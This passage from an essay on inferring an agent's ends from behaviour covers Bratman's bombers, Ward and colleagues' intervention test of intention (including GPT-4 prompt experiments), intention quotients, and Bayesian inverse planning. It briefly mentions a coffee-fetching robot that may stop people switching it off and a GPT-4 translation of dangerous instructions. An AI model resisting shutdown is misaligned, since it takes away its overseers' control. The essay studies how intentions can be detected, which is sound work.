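But the salt experiment doesn't fit Carruthers's account of how cues create goals, because salt had never rewarded those rats. He also uses "goal" more broadly than an observer looking for an adopted end should. He allows that an addict may have thought about the drug and given it up as a goal before a cue creates the goal again. The addict then plans how to get the drug without having decided to take it, and these plans may conflict with a resolution to quit that he still holds. Carruthers abandoned the paper after a reviewer pointed out its extensive overlap with Holton and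 Berridge's, so the two papers may disagree less than their terminology suggests.

### The man who turns on radios

Quinn's radio man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear music or the news, has no craving that we know of, and sees nothing good in turning radios on. Quinn used him to argue against the view that desires, understood as dispositions to act, give people reasons for what they do. The man's disposition may explain why he turns on a radio, but Quinn thought it gave him no reason to do so. He concluded that when a desire makes an action reasonable, it is because the person sees something good in the action or its result.

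A defender of the dispositional theory of desire can agree that the man in Quinn's example has no reason to turn on radios and still say that he wants them on, because what moves someone is a separate question from what justifies his actions. This reply protects the theory of desire but gives up the claim Quinn was attacking, that desires supply reasons.

The defender can also say that Quinn hasn't told us enough about the man. Wanting something usually involves several dispositions. If he wanted radios to be playing, we would expect him to plug in one that had come unplugged, and to leave a radio alone if somebody else had just turned it on. A power cut might annoy him. If none of this is true, he has something more like a tic, and a theory of desire needn't count it as a desire. If all of it is true, it is much more natural to say that he wants the radios on, even if we can't understand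 why.

The second reply is more useful to an observer, who can unplug the radio and watch what the man does. If he looks for the socket, he is trying to get the radio to play. He may still not have adopted this as an end, since he might never plan around radios, or even think about them until he sees one.

### Approving of a goal without acting on it

Carruthers's addict wishes he were doing something else, so he wants the drug without approving of taking it. Approving of something here means endorsing it on reflection. Wanting, liking and approving can occur in any combination. In the table, "wants" means that the person feels a pull to do the activity.

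| Wants | Likes | Approves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A keen gardener on a free Saturday |
| Yes | Yes | No | A smoker who enjoys every cigarette and wishes he didn't smoke |
| Yes | No | Yes | A chess player who thinks the game is good for her and spends every match in a state of dread |
| Yes | No | No | Carruthers starting another game of solitaire |
| No | Yes | Yes | A man who always enjoys swimming, thinks he should swim more, and can rarely be bothered |
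| No | Yes | No | A former smoker who would still enjoy a cigarette but no longer feels any pull |
| No | No | Yes | A nephew who thinks he ought to visit his dull uncle |
| No | No | No | Almost anyone, about being robbed |

When people talk about their goals, they mostly mention things they approve of. A woman who says her goal is to learn the cello may mean only that she likes the idea of being someone who is learning it. Such approval is different from an urge, which is an immediate pull towards something like a drink or a chair. People need goals as well as urges because they rarely feel an urge to do things like renewing their car insurance.

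A person can benefit from professing a goal even if she never pursues it. A man who has borrowed from his friends has a motive to tell them, and to believe, that he is looking for work. Writing "ring the dentist" on a list can relieve the worry of not having rung. One way to check whether a person is aiming at a goal is to ask what good she expects from reaching it. If she took it up because it suited her idea of herself, she may never have thought about what reaching it would do.

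People may care about a goal even if they do little to achieve it. Many people put off seeing a doctor about a worrying lump, and nobody infers that they don't mind dying. If the same people are slow to find a good hospital for their mother, that doesn't prove they don't love her.

Approval without any action is very weak evidence of an adopted end, but the observer should look for small actions before concluding that the agent hasn't adopted it. Approving of something often moves people to do what is easy, even when it isn't enough to make them do what is hard. Someone who has settled on a difficult goal can use the easy moments to prepare for the hard ones, as a dieter does by not buying biscuits he knows he would eat at home. If Joan gives a friend £50 to keep unless she goes running on Saturday, she is acting in order to get fit, even if she then oversleeps. If she talks about fitness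 for a year without doing anything like this, and turns down a neighbour who offers to take her running, she probably just approves of being fit.

### What a result allows an observer to say

Suppose Martin's wife starts having the same newspaper delivered, and he finds it on the breakfast table. The first morning is the most informative, because he has not yet experienced ending up with two copies.

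If he walks past the kiosk, the observer can say he had been buying the paper to have it. She can't yet say what he wanted it for, which might be the news, the crossword or something to hide behind on the train. She also can't say that he had adopted any of these as an end. To find out whether he has adopted the end of keeping up with the news, she would have to see what he does when neither copy is available.

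If he buys the paper anyway, she shouldn't call it a habit until she has ruled out other explanations. He may not have noticed the copy at home, or may have left it for his wife. He may also enjoy talking to the woman at the kiosk, in which case the delivery hasn't devalued what he goes there for. If none of these is true, and he can't think of any use for a second copy, habit is the most likely explanation. Even then, he may care about the news and have bought the paper that morning without thinking.

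If someone picks something up out of habit, then stops and puts it back, putting it back is better evidence of what they are trying to achieve than picking it up.

Suppose Martin buys cigarettes at the same kiosk and walks half a mile to another shop when the kiosk is closed, but says truthfully that he no longer enjoys smoking and wishes he could stop. Because he found another way to get cigarettes when the usual one failed, the observer can say that he is trying to get them, but not that he likes them. She would need to know what he has decided about quitting before calling smoking his end.

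## How to separate ends and means from side effects

An observer who is sure that an action was aimed at one of its results still has to work out which one. Knowing what the agent foresaw won't settle this, because people can foresee side effects too.

### Two bombers

Bratman's best-known example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints, is about two pilots who both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows this will also kill the children in the school next door, and after much worry he has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots foresee the children's deaths, but Terror Bomber intends them as a means to victory, while for Strategic Bomber they are a side effect.

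Suppose each pilot learns just before take-off that the children have left for the country and nobody will die. Terror Bomber has lost his means, so if he is still set on his plan, he will ask where the children went or look for another crowded building. Strategic Bomber will take off as planned, probably with relief. We could also watch what they do earlier in the week. Terror Bomber has to reject anything that would save the children, such as dropping leaflets to warn the town, but Strategic Bomber could drop the leaflets himself if they didn't endanger the raid.

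The Strategic Bomber's relief that the children are safe tells us less about his aim than the fact that he still takes off. A crueller bomber might be disappointed to hear that they were safe and still fly to the plant. He would have wanted them to die, but their deaths would have been a welcome side effect, not something he was flying there to achieve.

Jonathan Bennett questioned whether even Terror Bomber has to intend the deaths. Terror Bomber only needs people to believe, until the enemy surrenders, that the children are dead. His plan would work just as well if the children were safe in a shelter that nobody knew about. But this seems to show only that he could have used a different means. Ruth's patient could have recovered on another drug, but the doxycycline was still her means of curing him. If Terror Bomber expects people to believe that the children are dead because they are dead,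 he is relying on the deaths.

Philosophers mostly discuss the two pilots in connection with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral philosophy which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, argues that the example doesn't support the doctrine, because it leaves out what the pilots believe. If both think that killing children and destroying munitions would each weaken the enemy, it is hard to see why Terror Bomber chose the school, and that choice may be what we object to. If Strategic Bomber thinks that killing children would achieve nothing, he might have bombed the school if he had thought it would help.

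We can leave the moral question aside, as Bratman largely did, but Di Nucci's point is a useful warning. Evidence that a man didn't intend the deaths in one raid shows only what that raid was for, so he might still intend such deaths on another occasion.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The pilots were told that an outcome wouldn't happen. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead suppose that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action when another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be at least as happy not to water them, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

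In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance is worth 100 to him, the fire costs him 40, and he doesn't care what happens to the car.

| | Value to Bob of lighting the fire | Value to Bob of leaving the garage alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 100 − 40 = 60 | 0 |
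| The insurer will pay whatever he does | 60 | 100 |
| The car will be destroyed whatever he does | 60 | 0 |

Bob intended to get the money, because if the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone than to burn it. He did not intend to destroy the car, since lighting the fire would still be his better option even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The result is the same if Bob dislikes his neighbour a little. Suppose the loss of the car is worth 10 to him. The fire is then worth 70, and if the car is guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone is worth only 10. Like the cruel pilot, Bob happens to enjoy a side effect of what he does.

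The most likely result of an action can also fail the test. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would have guaranteed it and was still a worse option than operating. The robot intended the patient to survive, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient had been certain to live without surgery.

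The test identifies means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans and use the espresso machine, and it may have to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out, so it intends them all. To tell a means from the end it serves, an observer needs to consider cases where one happens without the other. If the enemy surrendered tonight, Terror Bomber would no longer have a reason to kill the children. If the children died but the enemy's government kept their deaths secret, he would still need another way to bring about a surrender, even though he had caused the deaths he intended.

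Ward and colleagues are trying to define what lawyers call direct intent. The law can also treat someone as intending a side effect that was almost certain to follow, as when a man blows up an aeroplane for the insurance and kills the passengers. So Bob can't defend himself over the car just by showing that he would have lit the fire without it.

### A donor with three reasons

The simple test fails when someone acts for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Giving also puts her on the mailing list for the charity's newsletter.

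Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her, the donation costs her 4, and the newsletter is worth nothing. Giving is worth 3 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 5. If the tax deduction were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 3, still less than 5, so she would go on giving. The same is true of the other two benefits. None of her reasons passes when tested separately, so we would have to conclude that she gave for no reason.

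The solution is to guarantee several outcomes together. With any two of the benefits guaranteed, keeping her money is worth 6, which beats 5. But keeping it is also worth 6 with the tax deduction, her friends' good opinion and the newsletter guaranteed, so this test alone would count the newsletter as intended. Ward and colleagues therefore require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would be enough. The set with the newsletter fails because the other two outcomes are enough without it. Each of the three real benefits belongs to a minimal pair, so the donor intended each of them.

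Taken strictly, the definition oddly implies that the donor intended each benefit and any two of them together, but not all three together, because two would have been enough. This is not a problem as long as the observer asks about each benefit separately.

When the sums are this simple, there is a shortcut. A set of benefits passes exactly when, without them, the action would be worth no more than it costs. The donor would still give if she lost one benefit, since the remaining 6 is more than the cost of 4, but not if she lost two. So an observer who can't guarantee an outcome can sometimes learn the same thing by ruling it out, as the news about the school did.

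This also shows when a bonus becomes a second reason to act. Bob's pleasure at the loss of the car was a bonus when it was worth 10 to him. If it were worth 50, he would burn down the garage even with the insurance money already in the bank, because the fire costs him only 40. Neither the money nor the loss of the car would then pass the test alone, but the two together would, so he would have intended both.

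One more refinement deals with luck. A spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield, which is sometimes to the east of them and sometimes to the west. On some days the signal doesn't get through, and a submarine that picks a direction at random blunders into the mines anyway. The spy wanted that to happen but didn't bring it about. So Ward and colleagues ask which outcomes the agent intended in which settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. The full condition compares the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation, with some other policy it could have followed:

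expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the other policy, with the outcomes in Y held fixed in the settings W

Y is the set of outcomes being tested, and the condition fixes them at the values the actual policy would have given them. Both Y and W must be minimal. The days when the signal fails are excluded from W because fixing the submarine's course on those days changes nothing.

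An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner went wrong in cases like this. Ward and colleagues apply it to a program that recommends videos and is rewarded for the time people spend watching. The best result for the program is that the viewer falls asleep with the app running, but the program can't influence whether that happens. Under the earlier definition, the program intends people to keep watching only when they fall asleep. Under the newer one, an agent can intend to cause only what it believes its decision affects.

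### When the observer doesn't know what the agent values

All these calculations use the agent's own utilities and beliefs, and an observer rarely knows either. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition. The observer intervenes by deliberately changing the agent's situation, then sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. If Bob puts his matches away when the insurer promises to pay regardless, he intended to get the money. The observer doesn't need to know that the money was worth 100 to him. The sets of outcomes and settings must again be minimal.

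Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, which means it adopts the best available policy under every possible intervention. It must also choose its original policy over an alternative only when the original brings strictly more utility.

The second condition is about ties. Suppose that burning the garage takes Bob no effort or money. Once the insurer has promised to pay either way, lighting the fire and leaving the garage alone are both worth 100 to him. On the subjective definition, he intended to get the money, because leaving the garage alone has become just as good. But he has no reason to change his plans, and if he lights the fire anyway, an observer will wrongly conclude that he wasn't after the money. Interventions are therefore more informative when the action takes some effort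 or expense, because the agent then has a reason to skip it.

Robust optimality is much harder to satisfy, because Bob must find out about the insurer's promise, believe it, see that it makes the fire pointless, and act on this straight away. Agents with strong habits fail the condition, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. So do people who are firmly committed to what they are doing, like the players who kept to their first restaurant after the staged drift. If Bob has been planning his fire for a month, he may go through with it even though he no longer needs to, and this can hide what the plan was for.

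A change in behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting an end where there may be none. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if the room is going to be warm anyway, so on the behavioural definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but consider it more appropriate for those that better fit the model of a rational agent. Even in people, passing the test doesn't show that they have adopted an end. Carruthers's addict would stop hunting for the drug if somebody handed it to him, but he may have resolved to give it up.

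### The banana game

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, then changed the prompt so that some outcome was already certain, and counted the model's behaviour as different if the meaning of its reply changed.

In one demonstration, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model suggested a long yellow fruit and asked the user to guess what it was. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, the model just agreed that a banana was a great choice. When the question mentioned an apple, the model approved of the apple but still hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. Ward and colleagues conclude that the model intended to make the user say "banana" but had no such intention for "apple".

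They then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it stopped pursuing that word and tried to get "banana", as we would expect if "monkey" was a means.

In the other main demonstration, GPT-4 had no assigned goal. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not try to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make the user seek medical help.

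The banana game is the better experiment. The researchers set the goal, so they could check that the test found it, and the apple comparison showed that mentioning a fruit wasn't enough to stop the hints. The ambulance case has no such comparison. It would have helped to see what GPT-4 advised if the user had added that a sister was on her way over. These are also single conversations, and Ward and colleagues warn that small differences in a prompt can affect a model's replies.

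They discuss one result that they themselves find doubtful. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions, but refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described. If we apply the definition mechanically, GPT-4 intended the user to gain that knowledge, since it refused to help when the user already had it.

Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations for the refusal. The extra sentence named the subject of the text, so GPT-4 may have recognised only then what it was translating. In that case the intervention changed GPT-4's beliefs, and the model hadn't intended to teach anybody anything dangerous. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and naming the subject made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The intervention would then have changed its priorities, and Ward and colleagues allow that GPT-4 may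 have intended to pass on the knowledge the first time. A third prompt could help separate the effects. If the user named the subject without claiming to know about it already, and GPT-4 still refused, then the guaranteed outcome didn't cause the original refusal.

### Measuring how far an agent leans towards an outcome

Accident investigators can't go back and guarantee an outcome before the crash. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, suggests examining the program that was in control and calculating what else it could have done. He uses three probabilities of reaching a given outcome from a given situation. P_max is the probability under the policy that makes the outcome most likely, P_min is the probability under the policy that makes it least likely, and P_agent is the probability under the agent's actual policy. He then defines two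 measures:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency is the amount of influence the agent has over the outcome, and the intention quotient is the share of that influence it uses to make the outcome more likely. Suppose a car's chance of hitting a pedestrian is 10 per cent with the most careful driving, 90 per cent with the most aggressive, and 70 per cent with the program in control. The program's agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A second later, the chance can only range from 90 to 95 per cent, and the program brakes as hard as it can. Its intention quotient is now 0, but its agency is only 0.05.

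Cano Córdoba combines several moments by weighting each quotient by the agency at that moment. The combined quotient for the two moments is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.85, or about 0.71. A plain average would be about 0.38, which would give the car far too much credit for braking when it was nearly too late.

Cano Córdoba tries the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck had blocked the view, and a puddle had made the road slippery. Over the whole sequence, the car's intention quotient was 0.73 and its average agency was 0.18. He had required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an agency of at least 0.5 to find evidence of intention, so he concluded that there wasn't enough evidence. He describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and says they should depend on the standard of proof. In cases like this, the next step is to examine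 variations on the accident, for example with a drier road or without the truck.

The result also depends on which policies the investigator allows for comparison. Cano Córdoba excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. A car that never moves would almost never hit anyone, and compared with that, even a careful driver would seem to be trying to hit pedestrians.

The quotient helps distinguish a deliberate result from an accident, but it can't separate a means from a foreseen side effect. If bombing the plant is certain to kill the children, Strategic Bomber makes their deaths as likely as any pilot could, so his intention quotient for the deaths is 1, the same as Terror Bomber's. The investigator could correct this by choosing a variation that moves the school to the other side of town. Strategic Bomber would still fly to the plant, and his quotient would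 drop to nearly zero, while Terror Bomber would fly to the school instead.

### Situations nobody has tried

An observer could try to skip the intervention and predict from past behaviour what the agent would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far this can work under generous assumptions, specifically whether the observer can rule out any of the agent's decisions in a new environment. The agent always chooses what it expects to be best, and the observer can see how good each result is. The agent is also "grounded", meaning it has accurate beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

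In one example, a hospital's AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. High blood pressure affects 40 per cent of patients. A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them, so patients who have high blood pressure and for whom A works make up 20 per cent of the total, compared with 40 per cent for B. The hospital now wants to use the system for people taking a second drug that gives everyone high blood pressure.

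Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond to A or B with that blood pressure. In the worst case for B, it would fail for all of them while A worked for all of them, and B's overall success rate would be 40 per cent against A's 80. In the best case, B would succeed with everyone while A succeeded with only 20 per cent. The advantage the system expects from B could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though she knows everything about how the system behaved before.

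The range would be narrower if more patients had already had that blood pressure, or if the observer had watched the system in several environments. It is wider if the system is pursuing something other than the patients' recovery. Suppose the system has its own measure of health, and we know only that this measure indicates recovery for at least 90 per cent of the patients who really recover. The range then becomes −0.64 to 0.82. We can't rule out anything if we don't know how the measure is related to recovery, or if the system learns that the patients' blood pressure will be different but no one specifies how.

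This is consistent with the theorem of Ward and colleagues, which assumes that we know how the agent would respond to every relevant intervention. Bellot and colleagues show how much less we can infer when we have only observed the agent. From years of records about Bob with an ordinary insurance policy, we may not be able to predict what he would do if the insurer paid regardless, so it is better to find out than to extrapolate.

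### How the test goes wrong

**Shared causes.** An intervention meant to guarantee one outcome may also bring about another. Suppose an observer wants to know whether Bob is trying to destroy the car. Bob hears that a fire is spreading up the street towards it, and he puts his matches away. This doesn't prove he was after the car, because the same fire is about to burn down his garage, and he may have wanted the insurance money for that. A better test would use a cause that affects only the car, such as a tow truck taking it to be crushed. The news about the school has the same weakness if the munitions workers have left town with their children, because the plant would then be idle and Strategic Bomber might stay at home too.

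**Mistaken beliefs.** Bob can't respond to a promise from his insurer if he hasn't opened the letter. If he burns down the garage that night, an observer learns nothing about whether he wanted the money. An agent may also fail to realise that two things are the same. Chisholm's man wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Before drawing a conclusion, an observer should find out what the agent had heard about the change and what he thought would follow from it.

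**Interventions the agent notices.** Most people would be suspicious if an insurer offered to pay for a garage that is still standing. Bob may put the matches away because he thinks somebody suspects him, in which case an unrelated call from the insurer would have stopped him too. The observer therefore needs a second intervention that is just as noticeable but leaves the money as uncertain as before, like the apple in the banana game. A routine call about his home contents policy might work. If Bob drops his plan after that call too, she can infer very little from his reaction to the offer about whether he wanted the money.

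## How to weigh rival ends against observed actions

An observer often has no chance to intervene. She sees somebody do a few things and has to judge which of several ends that would explain them is the most probable. One method is inverse planning, in which she works backward from what the person did to the ends that would have made it worth doing.

She begins by listing the candidate ends and giving each a prior, which is how probable she thought it before she saw anything. Then she works out each end's likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that end. Bayes' rule combines the two:

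P(end | actions) ∝ P(actions | end) × P(end)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies each end's prior by its likelihood, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. If the true end isn't on her list, its share of the probability goes to the wrong ends, so it is safer to list too many ends than too few.

### Coffee or the printer

Tom is standing in a corridor. Door A, with a coffee machine behind it, is five steps to his left, and door B, with a printer behind it, is five steps to his right. He can only go left or right, and each step counts as 1 against him until he reaches the door he wants. If he wants coffee, a first step to the left puts him four steps from door A, for a total of five. A first step to the right puts him six steps from it, for a total of seven.

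People don't always go the shorter way, so the observer needs a rule for how likely Tom is to take each step. She can use the noisy choice rule from the restaurant experiments, which makes the probability of a step proportional to exp(β · Q). Here Q is minus the total cost of taking that step and then going straight to the door he wants. If β is 1 and Tom wants coffee, he steps left with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 0.88. If he wants the printer, the costs are swapped and the probability that he steps left is 0.12.

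Suppose the observer thinks coffee and the printer equally probable, and Tom steps left. Her belief that he wants coffee becomes

(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

After a second step to the left it is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

Now suppose she knows that Tom gave up coffee in the spring, so she starts out thinking the printer is ten times as probable as coffee. Each step to the left multiplies the odds on coffee by about 7.4 (0.88 / 0.12, calculated before rounding). The odds start at 0.1 to 1. After one step they are 0.74 to 1, so she gives coffee a probability of 0.42 and still thinks he is probably going to the printer. After two steps the odds are about 5.5 to 1, and she gives coffee a probability of 0.85.

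Some steps give her no evidence about which door Tom wants. If he had come into the corridor from a side passage that joins it halfway between the doors, each step along the passage would have brought him one step closer to both, so it would have had a probability of 0.88 whichever he wanted. Multiplying the odds by 0.88 / 0.88 leaves them unchanged, however many such steps she sees. Ruth's call to the pharmacist was a step of this kind, because she would have made it for several different ends. Her decision against the hospital was more like Tom's turn to the left, which did change the odds.

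### What babies expect

People seem to reason in roughly this way before they can talk. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes two well-known experiments that measured how long babies looked at a scene. Psychologists usually take a longer look as a sign of surprise.

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed babies of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and not a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The babies looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, even though they had seen that movement before. They apparently expected the hand to go after the ball. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues had tested how babies expect an agent to pursue a goal. Their twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big one. When the obstacle was gone, the babies were surprised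 if the small circle still jumped, but not if it went straight across.

Babies also seem to notice when these expectations don't apply. If a shape takes a roundabout path from the start with nothing in its way, they form no particular expectation about what it will do next. They also don't expect a second person to share the first one's taste in toys. An observer using Bayes' rule should be equally cautious, because a path that is inefficient for every end she is considering gives her little reason to favour one over another.

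Babies might just expect things to move directly towards other things, so their looking times don't show that they calculate anything. Gergely and colleagues themselves proposed that babies relate an action to a goal and to the obstacles in the way, without thinking about anyone's beliefs. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children explain actions by beliefs and desires, and assume that people plan to gain the most for the least effort.

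### Aliens in a maze

Adults can give ratings, so researchers can compare their judgements with the numbers that Bayes' rule produces. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, told 16 people that they would see members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal. In each of 99 films, the alien was a dot on a grid with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap in it. The film stopped partway, and people rated how probable each goal was.

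The gap in the wall shows why the alien's whole path matters. Goal B was beyond the wall in the lower corner and goal A in the upper one. If the wall was solid, an alien that went round the top could have been going to either. If it had a gap, an alien bound for B would have saved time by going through it, so going round was evidence for A. Even when the alien's latest moves suited both goals equally, people who had seen it ignore the gap rated A nearly twice as probable as B.

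The researchers compared the ratings with four models. The first assumed that the alien kept one goal throughout. The second allowed the goal to change, and the third allowed a stop on the way to a final goal. The fourth considered only the alien's most recent move. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

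| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal looking back | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The score of 0.97 is less impressive because a model with no memory scored 0.96. All the models gave similar answers on most of the films, and the memoryless one failed mainly on films with a gap. The third experiment is better evidence that people infer ends, because participants had to apply what they had learned to a journey they had not seen.

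We can explain any path perfectly by supposing enough extra ends, such as stops along the way, so an explanation should start with a lower prior for each stop it adds. Baker and colleagues describe a person who walks home from work and goes a few blocks out of her way. One small detour could be chance. If she makes it at the same place every day, she is probably stopping at a shop, and if she also passes that place on her way home from the doctor's, the detour is hard to explain any other way. People in the experiment were also more likely to infer a stop when the detour was long and when the aliens they watched made it from several starting points.

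No single model did best in every task, so these results don't settle what people assume about ends in general. People also didn't have to infer everything from the aliens' actions, because the instructions said that the aliens had goals and, in the first two experiments, where the goals were.

### The truck that wasn't there

Tom knew what was behind both doors, and the aliens could apparently see the whole maze. In ordinary life people act on guesses, so an observer has to infer both the guess and the end they are pursuing.

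*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hungry student. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit his campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

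A man walks past a Korean food truck, sees a Lebanese truck round the corner, and turns back to the Korean one. He would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, and he would not have turned back if he liked Lebanese best. The remaining explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner. Sixteen people who watched an animation of this walk also judged that he liked Mexican best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. An observer who considered only the trucks in the picture would have missed what he wanted.

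The researchers' model does this by applying Bayes' rule to combinations of desire and belief. For each combination, it calculates what the student would see from where he stands, how that would change his beliefs, and how probable his next step would then be. The model closely matched people's ratings in two experiments. The researchers compared it with three alternatives. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, so it couldn't explain why he went to look. Another assumed that walking takes no effort, and the third used only the direction of his movements.

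A strong desire can still explain the same action as a confident belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effort of walking round the building takes away 4 units of the student's satisfaction. If Mexican food would give him 5 units more than Korean, the walk is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 80 per cent. If it would give him 20 more, any chance above 20 per cent is enough. The walk alone therefore doesn't show whether he slightly prefers Mexican food and is confident of finding the truck, or strongly prefers it and thinks the chance is low. It would help to know whether he had heard that the truck was coming.

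### Standing desires and today's destination

A student who likes Mexican food will probably like it for years, but he has to decide each day where to eat. A model that gives him only one state, called a "goal", can't distinguish his lasting taste from that day's decision. An observer who sees one lunch learns where he went that day, but needs to see many lunches to learn what he generally likes.

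*Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into a model of the restaurant game. The agent starts by giving equal weight to both restaurants. It also runs inverse planning on itself, guessing its destination from its own moves as an observer would. Once one restaurant seems likelier than the other by more than a set amount, the agent picks one, usually the likelier, and ignores the reward from the other. It then prefers squares that make its destination obvious. This model reproduced the persistence that a model with desires alone had missed, though the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to people's behaviour in the same experiment.

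In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) made the most recent attempt to recover all three states from people's movements. They simulated walkers in a place with 24 destinations of six kinds, such as classes and food. Each walker had a standing desire, represented by fixed odds of choosing each kind of activity and each place within it. Each also had beliefs about which places were open, and any belief that a place was closed was false because all of them were open. For each trip, the simulation drew a kind of activity, then a place of that kind that the walker believed to be open, and sent the walker there by a nearly direct route.

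The researchers trained a neural network to estimate a walker's desires from ten past trips, using five recent ones to help estimate its beliefs. A walker that has stopped going to a café it used to visit may think the café has closed. The network then had to predict the walker's current destination from these estimates and the path so far. It had no other access to the past trips, so the researchers could change one estimate and see how the prediction changed.

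The assumptions favored the network. The walkers acted on exactly the kinds of desires and beliefs it was meant to infer, had one destination per trip, and never changed their minds. The network was also trained on their true desires and beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

Given half of a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a Bayesian inverse planner and about 4 per cent for a random guess. Given the whole walk, the network was right 56 per cent of the time and the planner 93 per cent. The planner had the advantage of information about how the walkers moved. The network averaged over all the steps of a path, so the last and most informative step had little effect on its prediction.

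The network was much worse at inferring beliefs than desires. It scored 33 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the false beliefs it found with how many of its reports were correct. Removing the belief estimate changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers replaced a walker's desire for a class with a desire for food, the predictions moved clearly towards food, but when they gave the network the belief that the walker's destination was closed, the probability of that destination fell by only about two percentage points.

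Doering and colleagues also made the same changes in the simulation and checked where the walker would have gone. The network's first choice was right in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions. So it could often predict where a walker was going without being able to predict what the walker would do if it wanted or believed something else.

Even a perfect score would not have shown what the standing desire was. In the simulation, that desire is only a set of odds, which is closer to a revealed want than to being drawn to something. The walkers don't decide on a destination either, since the program picks one for them. The experiment tests whether a destination can be inferred, and it provides little evidence about whether an agent has adopted an end.

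### Wanting something and planning badly

Each of these methods assumes that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and very different pairs of planner and reward can produce the same one.

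Suppose Tom always goes to door A. Here are three accounts of each step he takes:

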